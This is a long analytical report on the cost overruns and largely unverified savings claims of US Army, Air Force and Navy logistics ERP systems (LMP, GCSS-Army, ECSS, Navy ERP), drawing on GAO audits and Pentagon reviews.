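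The Army ordered a "strategic pause" in 2005 and restructured the contract a year later. Program officials said they had underestimated the size and complexity of the work, according to GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2012). A second group of sites followed in May 2009 and the last group in October 2010, more than six years late.

The program office's progress reports were a poor guide to how well the system worked. On May 26, 2009, twelve days after Letterkenny Army Depot switched over, the depot rated 48 of its processes "red" because staff had not yet performed them in LMP as intended or had tried and failed. That same day, the program office rated LMP "green" on every element of its scorecard. The office checked whether people could log on, the software ran and training had taken place, and it accepted manual workarounds. Only the depot's rating was relevant to savings, because a clerk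 who works around the software saves no time. GAO also found that the Army had tested the software with simulated data, so the depots first tried to use their real data when they had work to do.

### Savings without a baseline

The program office's 2009 study forecast $750 million in benefits by fiscal year 2012 and an eventual return of more than two dollars for every dollar spent. The Army had spent $1.4 billion by the end of fiscal 2012, so the forecast benefits, even if fully realized, would have covered only about half the cost by then.

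Army budget documents for fiscal year 2014 projected a net benefit of nearly $1.3 billion through 2020. The forecast of a two-for-one return implies a net benefit at least as large as the total cost, but $1.3 billion was less than the Army had already spent. The two forecasts are consistent only if much of the return comes after 2020 or one of them left out some costs.

When GAO asked about savings in 2013, the Army blamed wartime swings in workload. These swings do make savings harder to measure, but an analyst can allow for them by recording the cost and time of each repair. The Army had more than three years to do that between starting the program and first using the system.

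The slow rollout gave the Army another chance to measure LMP's effect on repair costs. From 2003 to 2009, Tobyhanna ran on LMP while the Army's other four depots ran on the old systems, so the Army could have compared how costs changed at each. The comparison would have been rough because the depots repair different equipment, but better than no comparison.

The program office and two of the 14 sites that GAO visited did report financial benefits.

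| Reported benefit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Running costs of old systems avoided through fiscal 2012 | $114 million |
| Cheaper helicopter repairs at Corpus Christi Army Depot, fiscal 2012 | About $39 million |
| Storage costs avoided by disposing of surplus parts | $1.2 million |
| **Total** | **About $154 million** |

The total is about a fifth of the forecast, but that fraction is not a realization rate. The true sum could be higher because most sites supplied no figures, or lower because the reported figures are the Army's own estimates.

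The helicopter savings figure depends heavily on the missing baseline. Corpus Christi spent $7.58 million to repair each UH-60 Black Hawk in fiscal 2011 and $6.82 million in fiscal 2012. Officials calculated the savings by multiplying the difference, about $760,000, by the 51 helicopters repaired in the second year.

Higher volume cannot explain the whole improvement. The depot repaired 48 helicopters in the first year, and even if all its costs were fixed, spreading them over three more helicopters would have cut the unit cost by only about $450,000. But one earlier year is a weak baseline, and helicopters that arrive in better condition cost less to repair. And the depot credited the improvement to LMP combined with older systems, manual processes and a tracking tool its own staff had developed.

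Even if LMP produced the entire $39 million, only $16 million of it is a budget saving, because total spending on these repairs fell from about $364 million to $348 million. The other $23 million is what repairing the three additional helicopters would have cost at the old price. It counts as cost avoidance only if the Army would have paid for those repairs anyway.

### Better records

Some of LMP's clearest gains have no agreed dollar value. After sites switched to LMP, staff reviewed their stocks and entered more than $200 million worth of parts that the Army had already bought but never recorded in the old systems. Officials expected this to avoid some future purchases. Because the Army would save money only as depots used those parts in place of new ones, $200 million is closer to an upper limit on the savings than an estimate of them.

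The parts lists also improved. In August 2011 an Army support office checked lists at various sites and found 51 percent of the data accurate, against a standard of 95 percent. By May 2012 the figure was 92 percent. The old systems had not needed such accurate data, so LMP gave managers a reason to clean it up. But the 2011 result also means that buyers were still getting recommendations based on badly flawed lists eight years after the first depot began using the system. The Army has not estimated what the resulting purchases cost.

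### New costs at the sites

LMP also created work at Rock Island Arsenal, an equipment manufacturer in Illinois. The arsenal had previously reported production data automatically, but LMP could not do this. The arsenal therefore kept three old systems running for about $300,000 a year, built another for about $400,000, and hired people to manage them and type data into LMP. According to arsenal documents, these systems and staff cost an average of $3.6 million a year from fiscal 2013 to 2016.

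The extra cost at this one site equals about 14 percent of the $25 million a year that the department said it spent on the two systems LMP was replacing. Watervliet Arsenal in New York lost the same function, but GAO did not visit it. GAO reported that before the last group of sites switched over in 2010, one command planned to hire 172 more people in case the missing software came late, and another expected to hire 95 to enter data by hand.

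The Army scheduled about 188,000 hours of training, or roughly 100 working years, for the second group of sites alone. An analyst who counts freed hours as a benefit should subtract these training hours.

In 2010 the Army agreed to report to Congress on LMP's benefits and the cost of workarounds, but according to GAO it never did.

### How much the cost grew

GAO reported a life-cycle cost of $2.6 billion in 2010 and more than $4 billion in 2013. The two estimates are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. The later one runs from fiscal 2000 to 2026 and includes a second stage of the system, which the Army calls Increment 2.

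GAO's reports also differ on the period the first estimate covered. GAO gave it as fiscal 2000 through 2021, or 22 years, in both 2010 and 2013. But its 2012 report repeated program officials' statement that the estimate covered only 10 years.

| Estimate | Years covered | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.63 billion, on GAO's dates | 22 | $120 million |
| $2.63 billion, on the officials' statement | 10 | $263 million |
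| $4.06 billion, both stages | 27 | $150 million |
| First stage's share of that, $3.33 billion | 27 | $123 million |

On the 22-year reading, the annual cost of the first stage barely changed, and the increase comes from the longer period and the second stage. On the 10-year reading, the annual cost fell by more than half. The 22-year reading is more likely to be right, because the Army had spent $1.1 billion by the end of 2009, the program's tenth year. Even allowing for the delay, that is far less than the $2.6 billion implied by the 10-year reading.

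LMP's annual cost was steady, but the Army got less for its money than it had planned. On the original schedule, all sites would have used LMP for about 17 of the 22 years. The delay cut that to 11, leaving fewer years to realize the savings.

### The second stage

The Army justified Increment 2 partly by the need to track repairs on the workshop floor and produce auditable accounts, and partly by the expected financial benefits. The Army's August 2013 economic analysis estimated a cost of $730 million through fiscal 2026 and benefits of $1.37 billion. GAO reported these figures without testing them.

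| Source of benefit | Total, fiscal 2015–2026 ($ million) | How the Army classed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer support contractors | 543.2 | Budget saving |
| Less overtime | 189.2 | Budget saving |
| Old information technology switched off | 183.9 | Budget saving |
| Old ways of operating ended | 106.1 | Budget saving |
| Fewer depot and arsenal staff | 90.0 | Budget saving |
| Better management of repairs done at Army bases | 182.6 | Cost avoidance |
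| Automatic recording of items' unique numbers | 66.5 | Cost avoidance |
| Smaller stocks of parts that other agencies manage | 4.7 | Cost avoidance |
| **Total** | **1,366** | |

About four fifths of the forecast therefore consists of budget savings, which are the easiest kind to check afterwards. Item numbering actually saves staff time, since a scanner replaces recording by hand. The timing was less favorable, because the Army expected to spend $460 million on the second stage and gain only $39 million by the end of fiscal 2016. It expected 91 percent of the benefits to arrive between 2018 and 2026.

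Some of these benefits would come from fixing problems left by the first stage. One of the two old systems LMP was meant to replace was still running in 2013 because the Army had left one of that system's functions out of the first stage. Increment 2 would retire it. Rock Island also expected Increment 2 to replace the systems it was using to track production. If the analysts counted the cost of running these systems, part of the second stage's benefit came from ending expenses that the first stage had promised to end or had itself created.

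In an internal memo of June 2013, the Army also forecast savings by year, with contractor support, overtime and depot staffing expected to cost $30 million less in fiscal 2017, $60 million less in 2018 and $90 million less in 2019 and every year after. Officials told GAO that these were cuts to planned budgets. The cuts total $810 million through 2026, close to the $822 million forecast for the same three sources in the economic analysis, so both figures probably come from the same calculation.

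The staff cuts were to come from leaving posts empty when people quit or retired. Depots earn income by billing customers, mostly other parts of the military, so a smaller payroll would save those customers money only once the depots lowered their prices.

It is unknown whether the Army made these cuts. The software was fully deployed on September 2, 2016, within the planned deadline, according to *Logistics Modernization Program (LMP)*, from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. It also came in on budget, according to *2016 -- Not just another year for the LMP* (McMahon, 2016), an article from the program's own staff. Late delivery therefore cannot explain any missed savings, though it could have in the first stage.

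GAO had asked the Army to start tracking LMP's financial benefits, and later closed the recommendation as implemented because the Army had set up a process for doing so. But GAO added that "work remains to assess productivity improvements", which include the cuts planned in the memo. Smaller budgets would not show that LMP saved money either, since the workload may have fallen after the wars.

For the second stage, the Army began to record a baseline, including repair times, overtime, labor charges and the delay before staff entered data. LMP was already running by then, so these measurements can show what the second stage changed but not what the first did.

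### The $6 billion statement

Federal News Network's *Army says logistics IT system has saved at least $6 billion* reports an interview with Lieutenant Colonel Robert Williams, LMP's product manager, and Joshua Call of the Army Materiel Command. They said that LMP had eliminated $2 billion in maintenance costs for the old systems and cut $4 billion in unneeded spare parts. Federal News Network concluded that LMP had already saved more than the Army would spend on it through 2026. The article does not explain how the $2 billion and $4 billion were calculated or which years they cover.

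The first figure does not fit the department's own numbers. The two old systems cost $25 million a year to run, so it would take 80 years of running costs to reach $2 billion. The program office's estimate of $114 million through fiscal 2012 is consistent with those numbers, since it equals about four and a half years of running costs and the Army was switching the systems off site by site. To reach $2 billion by mid-2016, the Army would have had to save almost $1.9 billion more in less than four years.

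Several things could explain part of the gap:

- The $2 billion may be a forecast for the system's whole life. From 2003 to 2026 that would be about $87 million a year, still more than three times the reported cost.
- It may include other systems. The economic analysis for Increment 2 expected to save about $27 million a year from old technology and operations after 2017. Adding that to the $25 million gives $52 million a year, at which $2 billion takes 38 years.
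- The $25 million may be too low. GAO did not validate it, and it may leave out staff, contractors or computers that the sites paid for themselves.
- The Army may have counted what it would have cost to modernize the old systems, which could not produce auditable accounts. That would be a cost avoidance, not a saving on maintenance.

The officials may have used one or more of these in a sound calculation, but the published figures do not support $2 billion in maintenance savings.

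The $4 billion raises a different problem, because the Army has already paid for its surplus stock. If it holds 1,000 pumps that cost $1,000 each and finds that it needs only 600, it has already spent $400,000 on the 400 it doesn't need.

| What the Army does with the other 400 pumps | Saving |
|---|---|
| Scraps them | Storage costs only |
| Sells them | Storage costs and whatever a buyer pays |
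| Uses them up instead of ordering 400 more | $400,000 cost avoidance, once |
| Does the same, and the budget office withdraws the purchase money | $400,000 budget saving, once |

In every row, the Army could truthfully announce that it had cut its unneeded stock by $400,000. Officials at the Army's aviation and missile command reported a real case in 2013. They said that LMP had helped them identify surplus parts and that disposing of $3 billion worth had avoided $1.2 million in storage costs. That is a saving of about four cents for every $100 of parts. If the $4 billion announced in 2016 includes that disposal, three quarters of it brought almost no saving.

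Some of the $4 billion may have been canceled orders, which would have saved the Army much more than disposing of parts it already owned. Call said LMP also shows managers which purchases are on their way, and a manager who sees a surplus coming can cancel an order before the Army pays for it. But Call described the benefit as making the right decisions on "divesting our inventory", which sounds more like disposing of parts than canceling orders.

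The Army also needed fewer parts as the wars wound down, so some of the stock would have become surplus under any system. A baseline could have separated this effect from LMP's. In 2013 the command's headquarters told GAO that it could not quantify LMP's effect on the value of its stock, and the 2016 statement does not explain what had changed.

The stock records still had faults. The DoD Inspector General's *Army Needs to Improve Processes Over Government-Furnished Material Inventory Actions* (2015) found that the Army had not correctly recorded movements of material it supplies to contractors. The finding covers only one category of stock, but it is a reason to want an audit before accepting a total in the billions.

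The claim that LMP has paid for itself depends on counting the parts. Without them, the announced saving, even if correct, is $2 billion against a life-cycle cost of about $4 billion. The system's actual savings remain unknown. The Army still uses LMP and plans to merge it with its other ERP systems, including the Global Combat Support System-Army.

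## The Global Combat Support System-Army

The Army's depots and arsenals use LMP, but its combat units use a separate ERP system, the Global Combat Support System-Army (GCSS-Army), to order spare parts, schedule repairs and track equipment. The Army estimated that GCSS-Army would save $12 billion through fiscal year 2027, including about $6.1 billion in staff time. Of the defense forecasts in this report, this one most resembles current forecasts for AI, which often multiply the time a tool saves each worker by the number of workers and a wage.

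The project grew out of the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army had trouble tracking the equipment it was shipping home. According to GAO's *Army Logistics* (2015), the Army began an effort in 1995 that included writing its own software, then switched to a commercial product in 2003. It installed GCSS-Army in all tactical units of the active Army, National Guard and Reserve between November 2012 and November 2017, about two years later than first planned. Program officials blamed the delay on a decision to add units based at Army installations, a step the Army needed to take for its accounts to pass an audit.

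In 2012 officials estimated the life-cycle cost of GCSS-Army at $4.2 billion, up from $3.9 billion. That increase was small compared with the Marine Corps version, whose estimated cost grew nearly ninefold. The Army finished installing GCSS-Army and its units use it, so late delivery or cancellation cannot explain much of any shortfall in savings.

### Three parts of the forecast

The Army's economic analysis of November 2012 forecast $11.8 billion in benefits. By 2021 the total was $12 billion, but its composition had changed.

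| Part of the forecast | 2012 economic analysis | Figures GAO reported in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Old systems retired | About $1 billion | Not given separately |
| Cost avoidance | About $2 billion | Not given separately |
| Subtotal | About $3 billion | About $5.9 billion |
| Productivity | $8.8 billion | About $6.1 billion |
| **Total** | **$11.8 billion** | **About $12 billion** |

The first part, the $1 billion forecast, is the easiest to believe. The five systems that GCSS-Army was to replace cost $92 million a year to run, according to figures the department gave GAO in 2012, so ten years without them would save $920 million. At that rate, the Army would need about 130 years to save $12 billion.

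Most of the cost avoidance, $1.2 billion, was to come from fewer repeat orders. When a shipment is late or goes missing, a mechanic may order the part again, and the Army can end up paying for both. Another $700 million was to come from holding the right amount of stock and keeping better track of parts that can be repaired and reused.

Most of the productivity part, $6.8 billion, was to come from less time spent preparing and refining reports. Another $1.7 billion was to come from better supply planning and reporting. Both figures cover fiscal years 2018 to 2027.

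Between the two versions, the productivity part fell by $2.7 billion and the other two parts together rose by $2.9 billion. GAO does not explain the change. The Army may have revised its estimates or moved some benefits from one category to another.

The difference affects whether GCSS-Army pays for itself when the value of time saved is excluded. In the 2012 version, the other savings come to $3 billion, less than the system's cost of roughly $4 billion. In the later version, they come to $5.9 billion, more than the cost. This comparison is rough because it ignores discounting and the cost estimate may cover different years from the savings.

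### How many hours the forecast requires

Neither GAO report gives the number of hours the Army expected to save or the value it put on each hour, but one can estimate the hours from the published dollar totals.

The $6.1 billion in savings comes to about $36,000 for each of the 168,000 users the Army planned for, or about $3,600 a year if spread over the ten years from 2018 to 2027. The 2012 figure of $8.8 billion comes to about $52,000 per user, or $5,200 a year.

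| Assumed value of an hour | Hours each user must save a year for $6.1 billion | Hours each user must save a year for $8.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 121 | 175 |
| $50 | 73 | 105 |
| $70 | 52 | 75 |

If an hour of a user's time is worth $50, every user would have to save about an hour and a half a week for ten years to reach the lower forecast. That is about 12 million hours a year in total, the work of roughly 6,800 full-time staff.

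The 73 hours a year is an average over all 168,000 users, including part-time soldiers and people who log in only occasionally. That is about an hour and a half a week, which sounds modest for a supply sergeant who works in the system all day. But a member of the National Guard who serves one weekend a month and two weeks a year works roughly 300 hours, so 73 hours would be almost a quarter of that time.

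The 2012 forecast of $680 million a year in savings from reports alone is also hard to reach through meetings and briefings. If better data shortened a weekly maintenance meeting of 40 people by two and a half hours, the Army would save $260,000 a year at $50 per person per hour. It would need about 2,600 such meetings every week to reach the forecast, so most of the savings would have to come from routine paperwork in thousands of small units.

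For the $6.1 billion figure to be right, the hours saved must also be net of any new work the system creates, the full savings must start soon after the last units switch over, and the work people do in the freed time must be worth what the Army pays for it.

Even if all of this happened, the Army would spend less on payroll only if it then employed fewer people. An analyst following the Air Force manual would have reported this part of the forecast as about 122 million hours (at $50 each) and left it out of the dollar total, leaving $5.9 billion.

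### What soldiers gained

GAO's evidence on whether GCSS-Army saved time comes mainly from interviews. For its 2015 report, auditors visited two warehouses that used the first part of the system and a brigade at Fort Bliss, Texas, that used all of it. For its 2021 report, they held discussions with soldiers from six brigade-sized units. GAO cautioned in both reports that the results might not apply to the whole Army.

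Soldiers mostly praised the better view of parts and equipment. Under the old systems, a warehouse and its customers kept separate records, and a supply sergeant said reconciling them could take up to a week. With GCSS-Army, both sides saw the same record and no longer had to reconcile anything. Property staff at Fort Bliss said the inventory and paperwork for a change of company commander took days instead of weeks. Maintenance staff could look up a spare part in a nearby unit's stock and ask for it directly, instead of going through a higher command or a contractor.

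Reporting also improved, and the 2012 forecast had expected most of the productivity savings to come from it. The maintenance manager at Fort Bliss described a three-hour division meeting at which the brigade gave its status update in under five minutes, while units on the old systems were still collecting and clarifying their figures. Army officials told GAO in 2021 that commanders could push a button to produce a financial report that used to take up to six months.

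These accounts are good evidence that the system saved time on some tasks. They do not give an average for 168,000 people.

### What the system cost them

Some tasks took longer in GCSS-Army. Property officers told GAO that transferring equipment between units took 11 steps, up from two in the old system, and that an error in any step stopped the transaction. Two officers said they needed weeks to divide their records between equipment going overseas and equipment staying at home. One of them then spent months correcting a 60,000-item list after the unit returned. The Army later created a better procedure for this, and officials said every unit was using it by June 2020.

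Some of the extra steps are needed to produce the better reports. The old systems let soldiers skip steps, such as closing a work order, but GCSS-Army does not. A commander gets a complete report in seconds because a clerk has entered all the data. A forecast of savings that includes the commander's saved time but not the clerk's extra time will be too high.

GCSS-Army also did not work without a network connection. In 2011 the Army had required it to run for at least 48 hours while disconnected, but to stay on schedule and within budget, leaders decided to install it without this ability. Soldiers without a connection had to write down their transactions and enter them later. The Army planned to fix this by 2023. In October 2024, DVIDS's *Coming soon*, an article from the military's own media service, reported that a small group would test an offline version in January 2025 and that about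 15,000 users, or about 9 percent of GCSS-Army's planned users, would get it later that year.

Learning the system also took time. One warehouse that GAO visited for its 2015 report had a two-month backlog after switching over, and its managers assigned more people to clear it. Users reported that work returned to a more normal level once they knew the system. The Army planned up to 10 hours of online training and 40 hours of classroom training for each new user. If all 168,000 users had taken the maximum, they would have spent 8.4 million hours in training. At $50 an hour, that time would have been worth $420 million, about 70 percent of the savings forecast for a full year.

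In 2020 the Army's Quartermaster School, which trains supply soldiers, raised its GCSS-Army instruction from about 80 hours to 153 after soldiers said they needed more. The increase of about 73 hours happens to equal the time each user must save in a year to meet the lower forecast.

Soldiers told GAO that they also learned from experienced colleagues and social media groups about GCSS-Army. The Army did not know how many soldiers had completed the advanced courses for their jobs, because it tracked only some of the online training and left unit commanders to decide who had to take it. GAO warned that the Army might miss some of its forecast productivity savings as a result.

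### Whether anyone checked the total

The Army prepared to measure the benefits of GCSS-Army much better than it had for LMP. For warehouses, it collected 40 months of data from before the switch, including how long customers waited for parts. For maintenance and property records, it planned to measure repair times and accuracy, and to interview about 15 units on how many hours particular tasks took under the old systems. The Army could have used those interviews to test the productivity forecast directly. GAO called the plan a possible positive step but said it was too early to judge.

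The Army's formal review of the system, finished in April 2019, did not use that baseline to estimate savings. The reviewers assessed GCSS-Army on 30 measures, such as whether it recorded transactions accurately and stayed available. They rated it successful on 28 and only marginally successful on the other two, which covered training and part of its help desk support. One of the successful measures covered improvements to the efficiency of business processes, but none of the 30 was expressed in dollars. For seven of the measures, the reviewers drew on focus groups, expert interviews, and a survey to which 3.2 percent of users responded.

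GAO ran into the same problem. In September 2020 it sent a questionnaire to roughly 3,000 users who had recently returned from deployments. Fewer than 5 percent had answered after GAO used corrected addresses and sent reminders, and it decided not to use the results.

A 2014 GAO audit, described in InformationWeek's *GAO*, examined the schedule and cost estimates behind the decision to install GCSS-Army everywhere, but not the system's benefits. It found that the Army had fully met only one of eight standards and had not documented the results of its risk analysis. Neither of GAO's recommendations had been implemented when the Army finished installing the system.

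GAO repeated the $12 billion figure in 2021 as the Army's estimate, without testing it. No audit of the total appears to have been published since, although the Army's internal auditors may have examined it. The actual savings are unknown. The forecast period runs until September 2027, so the Army could still compare its baseline with current performance.

### The merger that the Army dropped

The Army began replacing GCSS-Army before the forecast period ended. Its Enterprise Business Systems-Convergence program (EBS-C) was to merge GCSS-Army with LMP, the General Fund Enterprise Business System and a fourth ERP system. *EBS-C merges key Army resource planning systems into one* (Wheaton, 2024) gave a first release in fiscal year 2026 and completion by 2032. The Army also intended to remove years of custom changes to its software and adopt standard commercial practices. ERP systems were supposed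 to involve this business process reengineering from the start.

In October 2024, less than seven years after the last units had switched to GCSS-Army, the Army chose Accenture Federal Services for the work under an agreement worth up to about $1 billion. The first software, for planning ammunition supplies, reached pilot users in July 2025. Christ (2025) reported in *Enterprise Business Systems* that the Army expected the merged system to eventually have 200,000 users.

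According to Washington Technology's *Army walks away from business system consolidation contract* (2026), the Army declined to renew the agreement when the first year ended on May 18, 2026. A spokeswoman said that the Army would modernize its existing systems instead of consolidating them. The Army had already put five of those systems, including GCSS-Army and LMP, under a single management office in August 2025, but they remain separate.

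Dropping the merger makes little difference to the $12 billion forecast, which ends in 2027, five years before the new system would have been complete. It matters more after 2027. GCSS-Army can keep producing whatever benefits it does now, and soldiers avoid another round of retraining and backlogs, but the Army loses any savings it expected from switching off the four old ERP systems. The Army will probably also have to pay to update them, since Christ listed the approaching end of their service life as a reason for the merger. An analyst who extends GCSS-Army's benefits past 2027 should add that expense to its life-cycle cost.

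Officials have reported far smaller savings from running the systems together. Pinder (2025), in *Army Shared Services Center progresses with Enterprise Resource Planning*, quotes an official who said that combining the systems' help desks saved $1 million a year. That is about $5 a year for each of the roughly 200,000 users. The savings came partly from lower facility costs, which a budget office can verify.

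In April 2026 the Army added a generative AI assistant to the GCSS-Army help desk, aiming to cut requests by at least 20 percent. Deegan (2026), in *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration*, gives results only for the accounting system, where the average time to resolve a request fell from one working day in January to 0.71 days in March. This shorter wait does not show whether the help desk cost less to run.

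The Army is also connecting GCSS-Army to simpler apps that soldiers can use in the field. *Connecting Soldiers to Army Business Systems* (Dietz, 2026) describes how a soldier without such an app had to return to a command center, log in, and know a part's name, its number and the unit's address code before a colleague could fulfill the order. The apps may save much of that time, but the Army had already forecast billions of dollars in time savings from GCSS-Army itself for the same years. Analysts could count some of the same hours twice if they measure the apps' savings against the slow process that GCSS-Army left in place and also keep the original forecast.

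## The Air Force's canceled logistics system and the Navy's completed one

The Air Force tried to run nearly all of its logistics on one ERP system, the Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS), while the Army divided its logistics between two, LMP and GCSS-Army. The Pentagon canceled ECSS in December 2012, after the Air Force had spent about $1.1 billion and received almost nothing it could use. The Navy built and completed its own ERP system during the same years.

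The Air Force had forecast $12.3 billion in benefits and the Navy $8.6 billion. The Air Force's canceled system, ECSS, produced none of its forecast benefits. The Navy's system may have come close to paying for itself, but the Navy has published results for only a small part of the savings it promised.

### A system 28 times larger than any other

The Air Force conceived ECSS in 2004, during a campaign to cut its operating and support costs by 10 percent by 2011. It planned to replace more than 420 aging systems with commercial software from Oracle that would serve over 250,000 people. It expected to save money by holding less stock, managing its suppliers better and switching off the old systems.

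Air Force reviewers later estimated that ECSS was 28 times larger than any other ERP system, finished or in development. They measured size by the number of interfaces, or links for exchanging data with other systems. According to GAO, the Navy's ERP system still had 44 interfaces to build in 2005. If the reviewers counted in the same way, ECSS would have needed more than 1,200. Engineers have to design and test each interface, then repair it whenever the system at either end changes.

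### Redesigning the work first

In December 2012 Senators John McCain and Carl Levin asked the Pentagon why ECSS had failed and why officials had taken so long to stop it. Gary Bliss, who directed the Pentagon office that investigates failing programs, replied in a memo the next August. According to his *Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program* (2013), the most fundamental cause was that the Air Force had not adequately described how its logistics staff worked or how they would work with the new system. He argued that an organization installing an ERP system is mainly buying a new way of working, and that the software is secondary.

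In business process reengineering, a team writes down the current, or "as-is", process and asks what each step is for. For example, a mechanic who needs a fuel pump fills in a request, a supervisor signs it, a clerk types it into the base's supply system, and a second clerk retypes it into the depot's system. Someone then telephones the depot to check that the request arrived. The signature may stop people from ordering expensive parts they don't need, but the retyping and the telephone call exist only because the two systems do not share data.

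The team then designs the "to-be" process, which produces savings by eliminating steps. The mechanic enters the request once, the supervisor approves only parts above a certain price, and the depot receives the order immediately.

If nobody does this work, programmers have to ask each office what it needs, and each office tends to describe what it already does. The programmers may then build a special screen for the second clerk, so the Air Force pays for the extra code and still employs both clerks. The Air Force also cannot safely switch off an old system until it knows everything that system does, as the Army found with LMP.

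Bliss acknowledged that mapping the work is difficult and expensive. It is especially hard in logistics because staff have to keep delivering parts throughout the change. Companies also struggle with it, and he noted that business publications had judged about two thirds of expensive ERP projects in the 1990s to be unsuccessful.

From the start, the Air Force's leaders had said in briefings and articles that the service would buy standard software and change its work to fit. Bliss found it "perplexing" that they did not follow their own plan. He explained that nobody had mapped the work well enough to enforce the plan, so project staff found it easier to let logistics specialists have the software changes they wanted than to refuse them.

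### From approval to cancellation

The Pentagon approved the start of ECSS in August 2005, using a cost and schedule estimate that the program office later described as "high risk - so briefed - and approved." Bliss explained that a high-risk estimate is effectively a best case. Officials therefore approved ECSS knowing it would probably cost more than estimated.

Bliss thought the estimate left out much of the custom programming, the cost of helping staff change how they worked, and the difficulty of moving data out of old systems. He wrote that the department often accepted such estimates at the time because it believed that transformation would save money, although the case for the program depended on the cost figures as well as the expected savings.

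The Air Force hired Oracle in October 2005, mistakenly believing that three of the company's products already worked together or could easily be made to. Officials discussed reopening the competition but kept the contract. Unsuccessful protests against the two main contract awards then delayed the program until March 2007.

From 2007 to 2009, the Air Force let its other main contractor, CSC, take the lead in defining the system's requirements. The Pentagon's cost office later listed this among the program's "perverse incentives". A contractor paid to build software has little reason to tell its customer to change procedures instead. CSC also lacked people who knew Oracle's products and had to add 66 after September 2009.

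The contract made the problem worse. A fixed price suits a buyer who knows exactly what it wants, but the Air Force kept changing its requirements, and each change reopened negotiations over the price. Bliss wrote that, in practice, the government ended up covering all of the contractor's costs without getting the detailed information it needed to judge the contractor's performance.

The program office also had no reliable measure of progress. It was supposed to compare the budgeted cost of finished work with its actual cost, a method called earned value management. In the early reports, the two figures were identical in every period. The office later dropped the requirement, saying the method did not work for fixed-price contracts.

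In September 2009 the Pentagon restructured ECSS and told the Air Force to work only on the first of four stages. By then, analysts expected importing and cleaning the old systems' data to cost $544 million more than estimated in 2005. Bliss did not count this as a cause of failure, because the Air Force canceled ECSS before it had to spend the money. But the increase matters when judging the savings forecast, because it equals about 80 percent of the benefits forecast for the first stage.

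The Pentagon restructured the program again after October 2010, splitting the first stage into four pilots and finally requiring detailed progress data. By September 2011 the data showed that even this smaller program was missing its targets. The Air Force spent much of 2012 studying alternatives and recommended cancellation that November.

### Benefits from stages that nobody was building

The first stage was forecast to bring $677 million in benefits, about 5 percent of the $12.3 billion forecast for the whole program. Yet in January 2011, more than a year after the Pentagon had limited work to that stage, the program office was still presenting the benefits of every stage. Nobody had a current estimate of what the later stages would cost. Bliss called this "especially pernicious" because officials could not weigh the benefits against the cost.

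The Air Force spent $1.1 billion on ECSS, more than the first stage was forecast to save. That stage would not have recovered the money even if it had worked perfectly and cost nothing more to finish and run. An organization makes the same mistake when it compares the savings from using an AI tool everywhere with the cost of a small pilot.

### Why officials kept going

Bliss found it hard to reconstruct why officials continued ECSS in 2009 and 2010. He thought excessive optimism, a preference for the status quo, and reluctance to write off money already spent all played a part.

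The Air Force also came to see ECSS as a way to meet the deadlines Congress had set for the department to make its accounts auditable. Several Air Force leaders said this hope contributed to the decision to continue the program in 2010. By 2012 they realized that ECSS would arrive too late for the audit and that the Air Force would have to keep paying for the old systems anyway.

Bliss reported to the under secretary whose office oversaw ECSS and signed the cancellation. In his memo, he criticized the program's managers much more harshly than the senior officials who approved each continuation, and he wrote that those officials had made their best efforts. His account of their decisions therefore calls for some caution, but his criticisms of the planning rest on program documents and the cost office's independent estimate.

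The Air Force's own reviewers were more forgiving. They blamed muddled governance, poor handling of change and frequent turnover of leaders, but concluded that much of the work "can be reused" and called ECSS a first step toward understanding the size of the task (Federal Times, *Report details factors behind flameout on $1B Air Force logistics project*, 2013).

FreightWaves' *Air Force laments IT crash* reports that Jamie Morin, the Air Force comptroller, told a Senate subcommittee he was "personally appalled" by how little the program had produced for the money. In July 2014 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations issued a bipartisan report on ECSS. In a floor speech that day, printed in the Congressional Record (2014), a senator blamed poor planning and called ECSS a prime example of a system that was designed to save money but wasted it. The senator spoke of "billions" in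 waste, which overstates the cost of ECSS alone.

ECSS is the first system discussed here with a known realization rate. The rate is zero, because ECSS never replaced the old systems. Any cut the Air Force made to its operating costs by 2011 had another cause. By canceling ECSS, the Air Force also committed itself to modernizing and maintaining the old systems, whose costs were expected to disappear in the forecast.

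### The Navy's pilots

Bliss cited the Navy as proof that a military service could install an ERP system in those years. He gave much of the credit to three pilot projects from which the Navy developed procedures "that it could live with." GAO counts four pilots, in the commands responsible for aircraft, ships, supplies and electronics. All four used software from the German company SAP, and together they cost about $1 billion.

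In 2005, by contrast, GAO had called the same pilots failures and said the money was largely wasted because the commands had built separate, incompatible systems. The Navy strongly disagreed, according to Computerwoche's *US gov't*.

Both judgments can be right. The pilots did not noticeably improve the Navy's daily operations, and the Navy planned to retire all four. But staff had used them for real work, so the Navy learned which procedures its people would accept. In *An Analysis of the Return on Investment of Navy Enterprise Resource Planning* (2011), the naval officers Kovack and Lindley draw another lesson from the pilots, which is that users have to help define what the system does. The Air Force's reviewers similarly defended ECSS as a step toward understanding the problem, but the Air Force had much less experience of real use to learn from.

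In July 2003 the Navy merged the pilots into a single program, Navy ERP. It first hired the consulting firm BearingPoint to build the whole system, then took over the integration work itself in January 2006, partly because a contractor had no authority to settle disagreements between Navy commands. Business process reengineering consists largely of settling such disagreements, since two commands that buy parts differently cannot both keep their old procedures. The Air Force had left much of this work to CSC.

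GAO also found that the Navy tracked the software's requirements well. In a random sample of 60 requirements, GAO's auditors could trace 58 back to a need and forward to a design and a test.

However, the Navy attempted much less than the Air Force. Its 2005 plan left out the depots that overhaul aircraft and ships, and it later dropped the part of the system for managing other maintenance. It planned for 86,000 users, about a third as many as ECSS. Because the two programs differed in both size and management, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more. The smaller size probably also made the reengineering easier, since the Navy had fewer procedures to map.

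Navy ERP still had serious problems. The aircraft command, the first to use it, struggled to convert its old data and adopt the new procedures, and the program office could not compel commands to do their share of the work. The life-cycle cost estimate rose from $1.87 billion in 2003 to $2.44 billion in 2007, and later to $2.7 billion. The estimates start in fiscal year 2003 or 2004, so they probably exclude most of the $1 billion spent on the pilots.

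### Where the $8.6 billion was to come from

The Navy's August 2007 economic analysis forecast benefits for fiscal years 2004 to 2023. GAO gives the amounts, and Kovack and Lindley describe the methods behind them.

| Source of benefit | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Old systems retired | $2.7 billion | Budgets of 138 systems, due to close between 2005 and 2015 |
| Smaller stocks | $3.3 billion | Results at 10 aerospace and defense companies |
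| Staff productivity | $2.7 billion | Staff reductions in industry |
| **Total, after rounding** | **$8.6 billion** | |
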